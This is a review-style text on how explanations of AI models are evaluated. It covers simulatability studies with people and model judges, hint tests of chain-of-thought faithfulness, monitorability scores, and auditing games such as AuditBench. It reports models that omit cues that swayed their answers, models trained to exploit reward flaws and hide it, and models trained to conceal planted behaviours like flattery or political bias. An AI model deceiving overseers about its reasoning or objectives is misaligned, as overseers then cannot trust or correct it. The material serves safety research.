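LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.3 points (±8.8), and similar examples raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 points (±8.6). None of the other 18 comparisons in the main results was statistically significant. Even if no explanation helped, one of the 20 comparisons would be expected to reach significance by chance, so the two positive results are tentative. The intervals are also wide, so the other methods could have produced useful gains that the study didn't detect.

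An explanation may not give readers the information they need to predict how the model will respond to an edited input. In one case, the model had rated a review of a "bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as sufficient for that prediction. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and had two other word changes. Anchor's rule did not apply to a review without "bittersweet", so it gave participants no basis for a prediction. The model rated the edited review negative, but only seven of 13 responses, across all the methods, predicted this.

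*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger study of feature attribution, with 1,150 participants and three real-world scenarios. How much a method helped people understand the system varied widely between scenarios, so a method that has helped in one application needs testing again in the next.

### What people like and what helps them

Ratings of explanations are much easier to collect than tests of prediction, but Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. Their participants rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". For film reviews, a rise from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in prediction accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. The combined explanations were among the highest rated but produced no clear gain in accuracy.

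Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, found that people's preferences between kinds of explanation can reverse when the task changes. They showed people pictures of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In another, 102 people answered the question themselves, and 65 of them saw both the AI's recommendation and an explanation. The explanation was either four pictures of similar meals or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised.

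| | Similar meals | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| *Predicting the AI's answer* | | |
| Accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| *Answering the question* | | |
| Share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

A researcher who ran only the prediction task would have found no difference in accuracy between the explanations and missed that people caught the AI's mistakes better with one than with the other. Most people who had done the real task preferred the explanation that left them worse at catching those mistakes, and they trusted it more, so asking which they preferred would have been even more misleading.

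Buçinca and colleagues suspect that mental effort is the reason. Predicting an AI's answer requires studying its explanation, but people making their own decisions can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. When 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, which forced them to pay attention, eight preferred the similar meals, as in the prediction task. The sample was very small, although the researchers repeated the two main experiments and got the same main results. The AI was simulated, so the study is evidence about how people respond to explanations, not about whether any explanation method is faithful.

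### Predicting a model and using it well

People can also predict a model accurately and still use it badly. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants in total estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two features or eight, and some participants saw its formula, which is a perfectly faithful explanation, while others didn't. In every condition, participants saw the same apartments and almost always the same predicted prices, so differences in their behaviour came from how the model was presented.

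The first experiment had 1,250 participants, recruited through Amazon's online platform for paid tasks. Those who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output, and those who saw the eight-feature formula were worst. But people who saw the two-feature formula did not follow the model more closely than those who saw eight features and no formula, even though most would have done better on typical apartments by copying its predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had chosen the sample size to give an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference in how closely these two groups followed the model.

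The formula also made people worse at correcting a serious mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high. People who saw the formula stayed closer to this price than people who didn't. In the fourth experiment, the difference nearly disappeared when a note pointed out the unusual layout. People who saw the formula had probably been too occupied with its details to notice the layout.

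### Over-reliance

In the experiment with meals, people answered correctly 46% of the time on their own, 68% with the AI's recommendations, and 74% with recommendations and explanations. The AI alone was right 75% of the time, so even with explanations, people did slightly worse than if they had accepted every recommendation.

More trust in an AI can look like better judgment. Suppose an AI answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and people accept 70% of its answers whether they are right or wrong. People then get 62 questions right, 56 by accepting correct answers and 6 by rejecting wrong ones. If explanations persuade them to accept 90% of its answers, again regardless of correctness, they get 72 + 2 = 74 right. Their accuracy rises by 12 points, but they catch only two of the AI's 20 mistakes instead of six. If the AI were right only half the time, the same increase in trust would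 not improve their accuracy.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noted that earlier studies found benefits from explanations only when the AI alone outperformed both the person and the team. They therefore tested an AI about as accurate as the participants, on three datasets. People working with the AI were more accurate than either the people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase this benefit. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Readers can't distinguish this effect from real understanding when a study reports only overall accuracy, so researchers should report accuracy separately for cases where the AI is right and where it is wrong.

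### Language models as participants

To avoid the cost of human studies, some researchers now give the prediction task to a language model, usually called a judge or simulator. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to predict how three small models would answer questions about Wikipedia passages. The judge saw a model's answer to one question, with or without an explanation, and predicted its answer to another question about the same passage. The gains, in percentage points, were as follows:

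| Explanation of the first answer | Gain across the three models |
|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| A reason written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential evidence, rewritten fluently | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential word or part of a word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

A control experiment suggests that the written reasoning is not as good an explanation as it seems. Hong and Roth gave the judge the reasoning of one model, Llama 3, and asked it to predict the other two models. Accuracy rose by an average of 18.2 points, compared with 20.3 points when the judge had those models' own reasoning. Most of the gain therefore came from information that would help anyone answer questions about the passage. For example, the reasoning might include the fact that the subject of the question never appears in the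 passage, in which case any competent model should decline to answer.

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026), Poché, Jourdan and colleagues found that simulators can score well without any explanation. Their simulators predicted how classifiers would label texts, such as short biographies labelled by profession. As in Hase and Bansal's study, errors were over-sampled so that the classifiers were wrong on half of the test texts. Given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, simulators still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Always choosing the correct label would have scored only 0.5, so these simulators must also have matched at least 40% of the classifiers' mistakes. Even when errors are over-sampled, a simulator can therefore score well by solving the task itself if it makes the same mistakes as the model, which may happen because some texts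 are ambiguous.

For three of the four simulators, explanations produced only small gains over the same prompt without them. The fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, showed the reverse pattern. The content of an explanation also sometimes made little difference. For a classifier that distinguished dentists from physicians and surgeons, one method described the concept behind "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry". Another listed "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against the label. Both methods had an average score of 0.712. Gains were clearest on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators had more trouble doing the task themselves.

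Researchers have tried to prevent this shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 0". The simulator then has to work out from the examples and explanations which outputs belong to which label. To test this, Poché and colleagues invented an explanation that names the predicted class. For example, it might attribute a prediction of Class 0 to the concept "surgeon". This reveals nothing about how the classifier works, but it beat every real method of finding concepts, because the simulator could learn from it what the hidden label meant. Removing the exact class names from explanations would not be enough, since a word such as "scalpel" could reveal the same information.

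Poché and colleagues do not claim that the simulators ignored explanations altogether. They tested only simulators with at most 15 billion parameters and without written reasoning. Larger models might make better use of explanations, but they would also be better at solving the task themselves.

### People and model judges on the same questions

The most direct check on these substitutes is to compare them with people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested 28 volunteers and two model judges on general-knowledge yes-or-no questions. The volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a question and predicted its answer to a modified version, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

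| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' accuracy | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Volunteers' confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

Hong and Roth describe this as an improvement in accuracy, but the evidence is weak. Even if all 700 answers in each round were independent, the 95% interval would run from about −3 to +7 points. Confidence rose far more than accuracy. Explanations sometimes misled people by drawing attention to a persuasive detail. One volunteer read that mail carriers had safer jobs than some other workers, and took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

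The judges seemed to benefit much more than the volunteers. Averaged over explanations from three models, accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for the weaker judge and 15 for the stronger one. The comparison isn't exact, because the volunteers saw only GPT-4's explanations and the judges could apparently decline to answer. Without explanations, the weaker judge scored 40.5% on one type of question, below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its improvement may come from attempting more questions.

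On the questions that people answered, the judge gave the same prediction as the volunteers only about 60% of the time, with or without explanations. Random yes-or-no answers would agree about half the time. A method that helps a model judge may therefore do little for a human reader. Researchers who want to use model judges in place of people need to show that the judges respond to explanations as the intended readers do.

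### Designing a sound study

Suppose a company wants to know whether explanations help its reviewers predict when a chat model will wrongly refuse a request. One group should see example requests and the model's replies, and a second group should see the same examples with explanations, so that any extra improvement in the second group comes from the explanations and not from more practice. A third group could see another model's explanations of the same requests. If it improves as much as the second group, reviewers are probably learning about the requests rather than the model.

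The baseline should also reflect what people could consult instead of an explanation. In fact-checking, for example, a reader might learn more from the source material than from an account of the model's reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) includes a user study of the roles evidence and explanations play in helping people check a model's verdicts.

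About half of the test requests should be ones the model handles wrongly, including both harmless requests it refuses and harmful ones it answers. Reviewers who assume the model always handles requests correctly would then score only about 50%. Hase and Bansal made sure their participants understood this balance. But people who expect so many errors may be more suspicious than they would be at work, so the company should also test reviewers on an ordinary mix of requests before estimating how well they will do in practice.

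To prevent leakage, the company should test reviewers on requests whose explanations they have not seen. It should also include a deliberately empty explanation, such as "the model refused because this is the kind of request it refuses". If reviewers predict the model as well with the empty explanation as with the real ones, the test is measuring something other than insight into the model. Poché and colleagues recommend this kind of control for automated studies, along with several simulators and tasks that the simulators can't easily solve from what they already know.

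The participants should be the reviewers, or people with similar knowledge and the same reasons to pay attention. A study of undergraduates predicting how a model classifies film reviews is poor evidence of how an engineer will use a circuit diagram, and workers paid a flat fee for a ten-minute task have little reason to examine an explanation closely. Even if an explanation clearly helps the right people predict the model, it may not help them make better decisions. To find out whether it does, the company would need an application-grounded test on real complaints. That test should count both the wrongful refusals that reviewers correct and the justified ones they overturn.

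## Testing a model's account of its own reasoning

A chain of thought is the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer. Many models will also give a reason afterwards if asked. Either account can sound right and still leave out what caused the answer. Nobody can look up a model's true reasons, so researchers test these accounts by creating situations in which they know at least one cause of the answer.

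### Hint tests

The best-known method is the hint test, which has three steps:

1. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question, and the model answers A.
2. The researcher asks again with a cue added, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C".
3. If the model switches to C, the researcher checks whether its written reasoning acknowledges the professor.

The acknowledgement rate is the share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue.

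Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023. They found that cues such as a suggested answer influenced models' answers on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but the models didn't mention the cues in their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

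*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reviewed both studies and repeated the second with 12 openly available models and 498 questions. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The low figures from 2025 therefore do not apply to all reasoning models.

The rates also depend on how researchers score the cases. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with people, agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06, where 0 is the level expected by chance.

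The result also depends on which text the researcher reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a keyword search of 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced the model's answer. The hint appeared in the preliminary reasoning in 88% of them but in the visible answer in only 33%. A user who sees only the answer would miss most of these references.

### What a missed mention proves

A model's stated reasoning is defective if it omits a cue that changed the answer, but the researcher first has to establish that the cue changed it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that models spontaneously acknowledged hints in only 20.7% of 1,908 trials. But it describes these as hints that could influence the output, and omitting a hint that had no effect on the answer is not a defect.

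Asking a question once with a cue and once without it also gives only weak evidence that the cue influenced the answer, because a model's answers vary from sample to sample. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers with the cue and ten without. They counted the cue as a cause only if it raised the share of answers matching the cue by at least 50 percentage points.

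Other cases, in which the cue made almost no difference, exposed the opposite error. In one experiment, users described a personal conflict, said who they thought was at fault, and asked a model for its verdict. When Claude Opus 4.8 read the conversations and explained the verdicts, it attributed every one to the user's opinion, including those that would have been the same without that opinion. A test that checked only whether explanations mentioned the user's opinion would have given these a perfect score.

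In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that reasoning is not always unfaithful when it fails to mention a hint that influenced the answer. A short text cannot include everything that influenced a large computation, so it may be incomplete without being false. In their hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of the switched answers came with reasoning that did not mention the hint. When they replaced that reasoning with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one, so the reasoning had affected those answers.

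Their analysis also found that part of a hint's influence can pass through reasoning that never mentions the hint. For example, a hint that a professor favours C might lead the model to write an argument for C, which then leads it to answer C. This finding is good evidence that written reasoning can affect the answer. But someone who reads the argument still won't learn that the model would have argued for A if the professor had not favoured C.

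Their other evidence for incompleteness is weaker. They sampled many replies to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k replies would mention the hint. If n replies switch to the hinted answer and c of them mention the hint, then

faithful@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

averaged over questions. With ten switched replies, two mentions and k = 5, the score is 1 − 56/252 = 0.78. For one model, the score for the professor hint approached 0.9 at k = 16, which Zaman and Srivastava take as a sign that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is really incompleteness. However, a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its replies has an 89% chance of doing so at least once in 16. The score barely rose for hints hidden in metadata or in a visual pattern, as one would expect if the models almost never mentioned them. And a person overseeing a model usually has one reply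 to read, not 16.

A model's failure to mention the hint does not prove that the rest of its reasoning is false, that the reasoning had no effect, or that the model omitted the hint in order to deceive. A high acknowledgement rate also does not show that the model reports other influences, because the test covers only the hint that the researcher planted.

### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Hint tests only work on models that fall for hints, and newer models do so less often. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore propose a test that needs no trick. It adapts the simulatability protocol, in which someone predicts a model's outputs with and without an explanation. Their score, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), divides the improvement in accuracy by the largest improvement possible:

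NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose a reader predicts the model correctly 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them. The improvement is 9 points out of a possible 30, so NSG is 9/30 = 0.30. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no benefit, and a negative score means the explanations made the reader's predictions less accurate. The division magnifies noise when accuracy without explanations is already high. If it were 95%, a gain of 1.5 points would give the same score of 0.30.

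Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They turned records from seven datasets into short descriptions, for example of a patient who may have heart disease, and each model gave a verdict with an explanation. Five other language models then predicted the original model's verdict on a second record that differed in at most two features. The second record was also a real one from the same dataset, so the comparison did not depend on artificial edits. The test used 7,000 pairs of records, 1,000 from each dataset.

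Every model's explanations raised accuracy, with gains ranging from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which corresponds to an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%. Average NSG varied from 6.0% on moral dilemmas about self-driving cars to 42.8% on diabetes.

Some explanations misled the predictors. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. The rates they list range from 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the men and women changed places.

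Most models could not reach an NSG of 100% even with perfect explanations, because they sometimes answer the same question differently and so are partly unpredictable. Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest achievable score for two models. Qwen3-32B scored 35.6% out of a possible 77.8%, and Gemma 3 27B scored 34.9% out of a possible 91.0%. The scores are nearly equal, but Qwen's is 46% of its maximum and Gemma's is 38%.

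*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more serious weakness, found by running the same seven tasks on three smaller models with their chains of thought as the explanations. When the second record changed the model's answer, reading the reasoning lowered the predictors' accuracy by 2 to 3 points. A predictor that knew the model's usual answers would have gained 6 to 10 points. The overall benefit must therefore have come from pairs where the answer stayed the same.

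One example involves two patients who differed only in their genetic risk of diabetes. The model's reasoning about the first patient discounted genetic risk and concluded that glucose was the main factor. All three predictors predicted the same answer for the second patient, but the model's answer changed from no to yes. These models have only 4 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. Still, people often want an explanation so they can find out what would change a decision, so studies should report NSG separately for changed and unchanged answers.

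### Evidence on self-knowledge

An explanation might help a predictor simply because it contains sensible remarks about heart disease. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They used the three best models in each family and measured NSG again:

| Family explained | Model's own explanations | Another family's explanations |
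|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better than another model's in every model family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks. The advantage is small, since another model's explanation provided about 90% of the benefit.

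The advantage may also have a simpler source than introspection. A model that weighs age heavily when it diagnoses patients may also tend to mention age when it explains diagnoses, even if it has not observed its own processing. An outside model with different habits would be more likely to stress the wrong feature.

If that is the source, an outsider who studies the model's behaviour should learn to predict it as well as the model does. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 23,944 examples to predict how edits to a prompt would change Qwen's behaviour, and did the same for Llama's behaviour. As expected, neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. However, they note that another team found a self-knowledge advantage for the same two models in hint tests. They suggest that such effects may be fragile, or may appear only after more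 training when the behaviour is as varied as it was here.

### Unusual behaviour on open-ended prompts

Karvonen and colleagues, whose study appeared in August 2026, wanted to test explanations of behaviour that nobody had planted. Their automated procedure, CHIVE, works as follows:

1. The target model answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
2. A second model, typically Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour.
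3. An agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. A judge checks how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a short function, `randomNum(max, min)`, can return. The function multiplies a random fraction by its first input, rounds down and adds its second, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30. The names "max" and "min" had evidently caused the mistake.

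CHIVE can also find false reasons without a planted hint. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. But when the agent moved the title from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in only four of 30 replies.

Karvonen and colleagues evaluated explanations by giving simulators a conversation and a proposed edit, and asking whether the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as effective if it changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and ineffective if it changed the rate by 15 points or less. Five simulators, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, made predictions with and without the target model's explanation of its own behaviour. The explanations did not improve the predictions, whether they came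 from Qwen3-8B or the much larger Qwen3.5-397B.

Training the two models on CHIVE's explanations did not consistently help. Weak simulators did better with the trained models' explanations, but strong ones did worse, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Tools that read the target model's activations, including sparse autoencoders, did not help either. On Gemma 3 27B, Claude Opus 4.8 had an AUC of 0.814 from the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 when it also had one of three tools.

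These results appear to contradict the positive case from Mayne and colleagues, but the two designs are quite different:

| | Mayne and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the model explains | A yes-or-no style verdict on a short, structured description | A mistake or other unexpected behaviour in an open-ended reply |
| What changes | One or two features, by switching to another real record | Part of the prompt that an investigator suspected |
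| What the simulator predicts | The model's new verdict | Whether the behaviour becomes much more or less common |
| What the simulator sees without an explanation | The description and the verdict | The whole conversation |
| Models explained | 18, including leading commercial models | Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B |

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference in tasks may be responsible. A model that diagnoses diabetes probably relies on familiar factors such as glucose, and it can name them. The influence of a variable's name or a title's place in a list is harder to guess, and the models may have no better access to it than their readers do. The choice of models is a less likely explanation, because the best Qwen 3 models did as well as most others on the structured tasks.

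The mix of test cases may also matter. About half of the edits in the CHIVE evaluation changed the behaviour, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that reasoning misled predictors on pairs like these. The conversation also gives the simulator a lot of information, which leaves less for an explanation to add. The negative result is probably more relevant to safety, since investigators are most likely to need an explanation when a model does something unexpected.

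Karvonen and colleagues succeeded with a narrower kind of training, in which models learned to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change their behaviour. Before training, Qwen3-8B said yes every time it was asked whether a user's opinion had swayed its verdict. Afterwards, it correctly said yes for 82% of the verdicts that the opinion had changed and wrongly said yes for 9% of the others, although its training had not included hint tests. But the user has to think of the right edit to ask about, and anyone who can edit the prompt could instead make the edit and see whether the behaviour changes.

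### Models' own reasons and highlighted evidence

Feature attribution can produce an explanation without asking the model for one, because a program can turn the highest-scoring parts of the input into a sentence. Hong and Roth found that quoting the passage's most influential sentence helped a model acting as judge far more than a reason written after the answer did, but less than reasoning written before it. Quoting the top three sentences instead of one raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 percentage points.

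Adding the most influential words to a single quoted sentence reduced the gain from 13.8 to 8.6 points, so more detail did not always help. The ranking was similar when DeepSeek-R1 was the judge for one of the models. Most of the benefit of written reasoning carried over to other models, so its lead does not make it more faithful than an attribution. A reader who wants to predict a model may learn more from the evidence it relied on than from the justification it generates afterwards.

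### Faithfulness without monitorability, and the reverse

Safety researchers often read a chain of thought to catch something specific, such as a plan to cheat on a test. The relevant measure for that purpose is monitorability, which is how well a specified monitor (a person or another model) can detect a property of interest from the reasoning.

Researchers measure it directly by comparing the monitor's verdicts with known cases. Guan and colleagues (2025) proposed a score called g-mean². Leaving out some adjustments, it multiplies two rates:

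g-mean² = share of influenced answers that the monitor flags × share of other answers that it clears

A monitor that flags 80% of influenced answers and clears 90% of the others scores 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, so this scoring penalizes the error that Claude Opus 4.8 made with the users' opinions.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses two indirect scores that take less computation. *Legibility* is whether the user could follow the reasoning, and *coverage* is whether the reasoning contains every step the user would need to reach the same answer. A language model grades both from 0 to 4, looking only at responses that answer difficult problems correctly. With grades converted to percentages, five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, scored at least 97% for legibility and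 95% for coverage.

These high scores are evidence that the reasoning is readable under normal conditions. They don't show that a monitor would catch a model trying to avoid detection, and Emmons and colleagues recommend separate stress tests for that. The scores also describe models from 2025 and may not apply to newer ones. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

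The restriction to difficult problems is deliberate. A model can copy a planted answer without writing anything about it, but it may need to write out the steps if it has to calculate the answer from the hint. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) describes a replication of this effect in eleven models. So a model's failure to mention simple hints is a poor guide to how much it would reveal while carrying out a complicated plan. But as models learn to do more without writing out steps, fewer tasks will require them to do so.

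Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that neither faithfulness nor monitorability implies the other. Reasoning can be faithful but too technical for the monitor to assess. A monitor may also detect an influence because it happens to appear in the reasoning, even if the rest is invented.

The first case study examined models that looked for security flaws in code. The researchers found a direction in one model's activations associated with identifying a flaw. Ablating it changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions, so it probably influenced the answer somewhat. A jury of three OpenAI models then judged whether the analyses were correct. The jury had the code, the reasoning and a reference answer, but it was right only 42% of the time, while always answering "correct"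 would have been right 53% of the time. Across three tested models, the jury rejected only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses.

In the second case study, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed because of a hint from an authority. But seven analyses of the model's internals could not isolate a compact mechanism behind the change, and it remained unverified whether the reasoning was faithful.

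Neither study is a clean example of faithfulness without monitorability, or the reverse. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the ablation does not fully validate the reasoning in the first. In the second, a rule based only on the final answer did as well as the monitor, so the reasoning may have contributed nothing. The two properties are still distinct, because faithfulness is a relation between the reasoning and the model, while monitorability also depends on the monitor's skill. Li and colleagues want anyone making a claim about oversight to name the property and the text examined, and to mark each step of the argument as supported, unsupported or assumed. Naming the text matters because a developer may release only a summary, which can omit passages a monitor needs.

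### Training models to reason more briefly

Long reasoning is expensive, so developers train models to shorten it. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured what this does to both properties. They trained three models with three methods, which gave 15 combinations of model and setting:

- ThinkPrune cuts off any training response that exceeds a fixed limit.
- L1 puts a target length in the prompt and penalises departures from it.
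- A group length penalty rewards correct responses that are shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem.

NSG fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. In Olmo3-7B, L1 shortened the reasoning by about 70% and reduced NSG from 38.4% to around 21%. But the group length penalty shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% and raised its NSG from 29.8% to 33.1%, so shorter reasoning was not always less informative.

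Most of the losses came from less consistent answers. Before training, Olmo3-7B diagnosed diabetes almost entirely by glucose level and named glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training with a medium length target, it still described glucose as the main risk in its reasoning, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably. NSG on that task dropped from 76.7% to 11.8%. Across the 15 settings, the change in NSG correlated more closely with the change in consistency (0.87) than with the change in length (0.46). A lower NSG after training therefore does not by itself show that the model has started to leave things out, and evaluators should also measure its consistency.

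Monitorability fell less. When the cue was a user's preference, g-mean² never dropped by more than 0.08, even though the reasoning was up to 70% shorter. For misleading cues in medical questions, such as a remark that most colleagues favoured a certain answer, most losses were 0.1 or less. The exception was L1 with its shortest target, 512 tokens, which lowered the score by more than 0.2 in all three models.

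At that target, Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the cue. Qwen3-4B more often still mentioned it but changed its role, with lines such as "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect". A keyword search would count that line as an acknowledgement, although it presents the colleagues' opinion as agreeing with the model's conclusion rather than as the reason for it.

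## Testing whether explanations help with safety work

Safety teams want explanations that help them with tasks such as finding a hidden flaw before a model's release. A researcher can test whether an explanation helps by comparing how well auditors do on a safety task with and without it. The comparison also needs to include the best simple alternative, because an SAE that is better than no tools is still a poor choice if auditors find more by asking the model well-chosen questions for an hour.

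### Auditing games

In an *auditing game*, one team trains a model to have a hidden objective or behaviour, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it with a given set of tools. The organisers know what was hidden, so they can score the auditors, which would be impossible with an ordinary model whose flaws are unknown.

Marks and colleagues ran an early game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model had learned to exploit flaws in its reward and to hide this, like the model with undisclosed motives that Lindsey and colleagues studied. Four human teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it.

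One model and four teams are too few to show which tools accounted for the results, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the test. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat it from scratch as often as needed.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, extended the game to 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model flatters every user, one subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and one gives Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise while treating everyone else normally. All are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and each behaviour comes in four versions, because the researchers varied two steps of the training:

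- *Planting the behaviour.* Some models learned from conversations that demonstrate the behaviour. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the behaviour had appeared.
- *Concealing it.* Some models only imitated replies that kept the secret. Others also received a penalty for replies that confessed (a method called KTO), which made them harder to crack.

Concealment training with KTO was necessary because many models admitted the behaviour. In a blog post on the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before this training and about 2% after it.

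The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target model, and in most runs it had one additional tool. At the end, it named up to ten candidate behaviours, and the run counted as a success if a language model judged that any of them matched. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool. Some of the results were:

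| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Target continues raw text, many automatic prompts | 58.0% |
| Target writes the user's messages, many automatic prompts | 53.2% |
| Target must begin its reply with given words, many automatic prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of tests by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

With the three best tools, a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time, and the agent reads the target model's responses. None of these tools examines the model's internals. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same tools scored no better than ordinary chat.

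Tools that read or change activations did worse overall. They included SAEs, two kinds of steering, the *logit lens* (which converts activations from a middle layer directly into guesses at the next token) and *activation oracles* (models trained to describe another model's activations in words). On the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and received the weaker concealment training, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with KTO, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. On the hardest targets, which had learned from conversations and received KTO, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 made the agent worse.

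Some tools had large effects that these averages don't show. One model expresses scepticism about AI regulation when users discuss specific laws. In one version of it, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with an SAE, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 each with two of the prompt-writing tools. The SAE had features for AI governance, which led the agent to ask about policy. No internal tool helped with the model that praises Anthropic's researchers. Making that model write its own user messages did help, because it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tried saying the same.

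The comparison is somewhat uneven because the agent could give the prompt-writing tools a hint about what to explore, whereas the SAE, logit lens and activation oracle always returned results for the same 50 general prompts. AuditBench is therefore good evidence about these tools as the researchers set them up, but weaker evidence about what an expert could learn from the same activations.

### Tools that work alone but do not help an auditor

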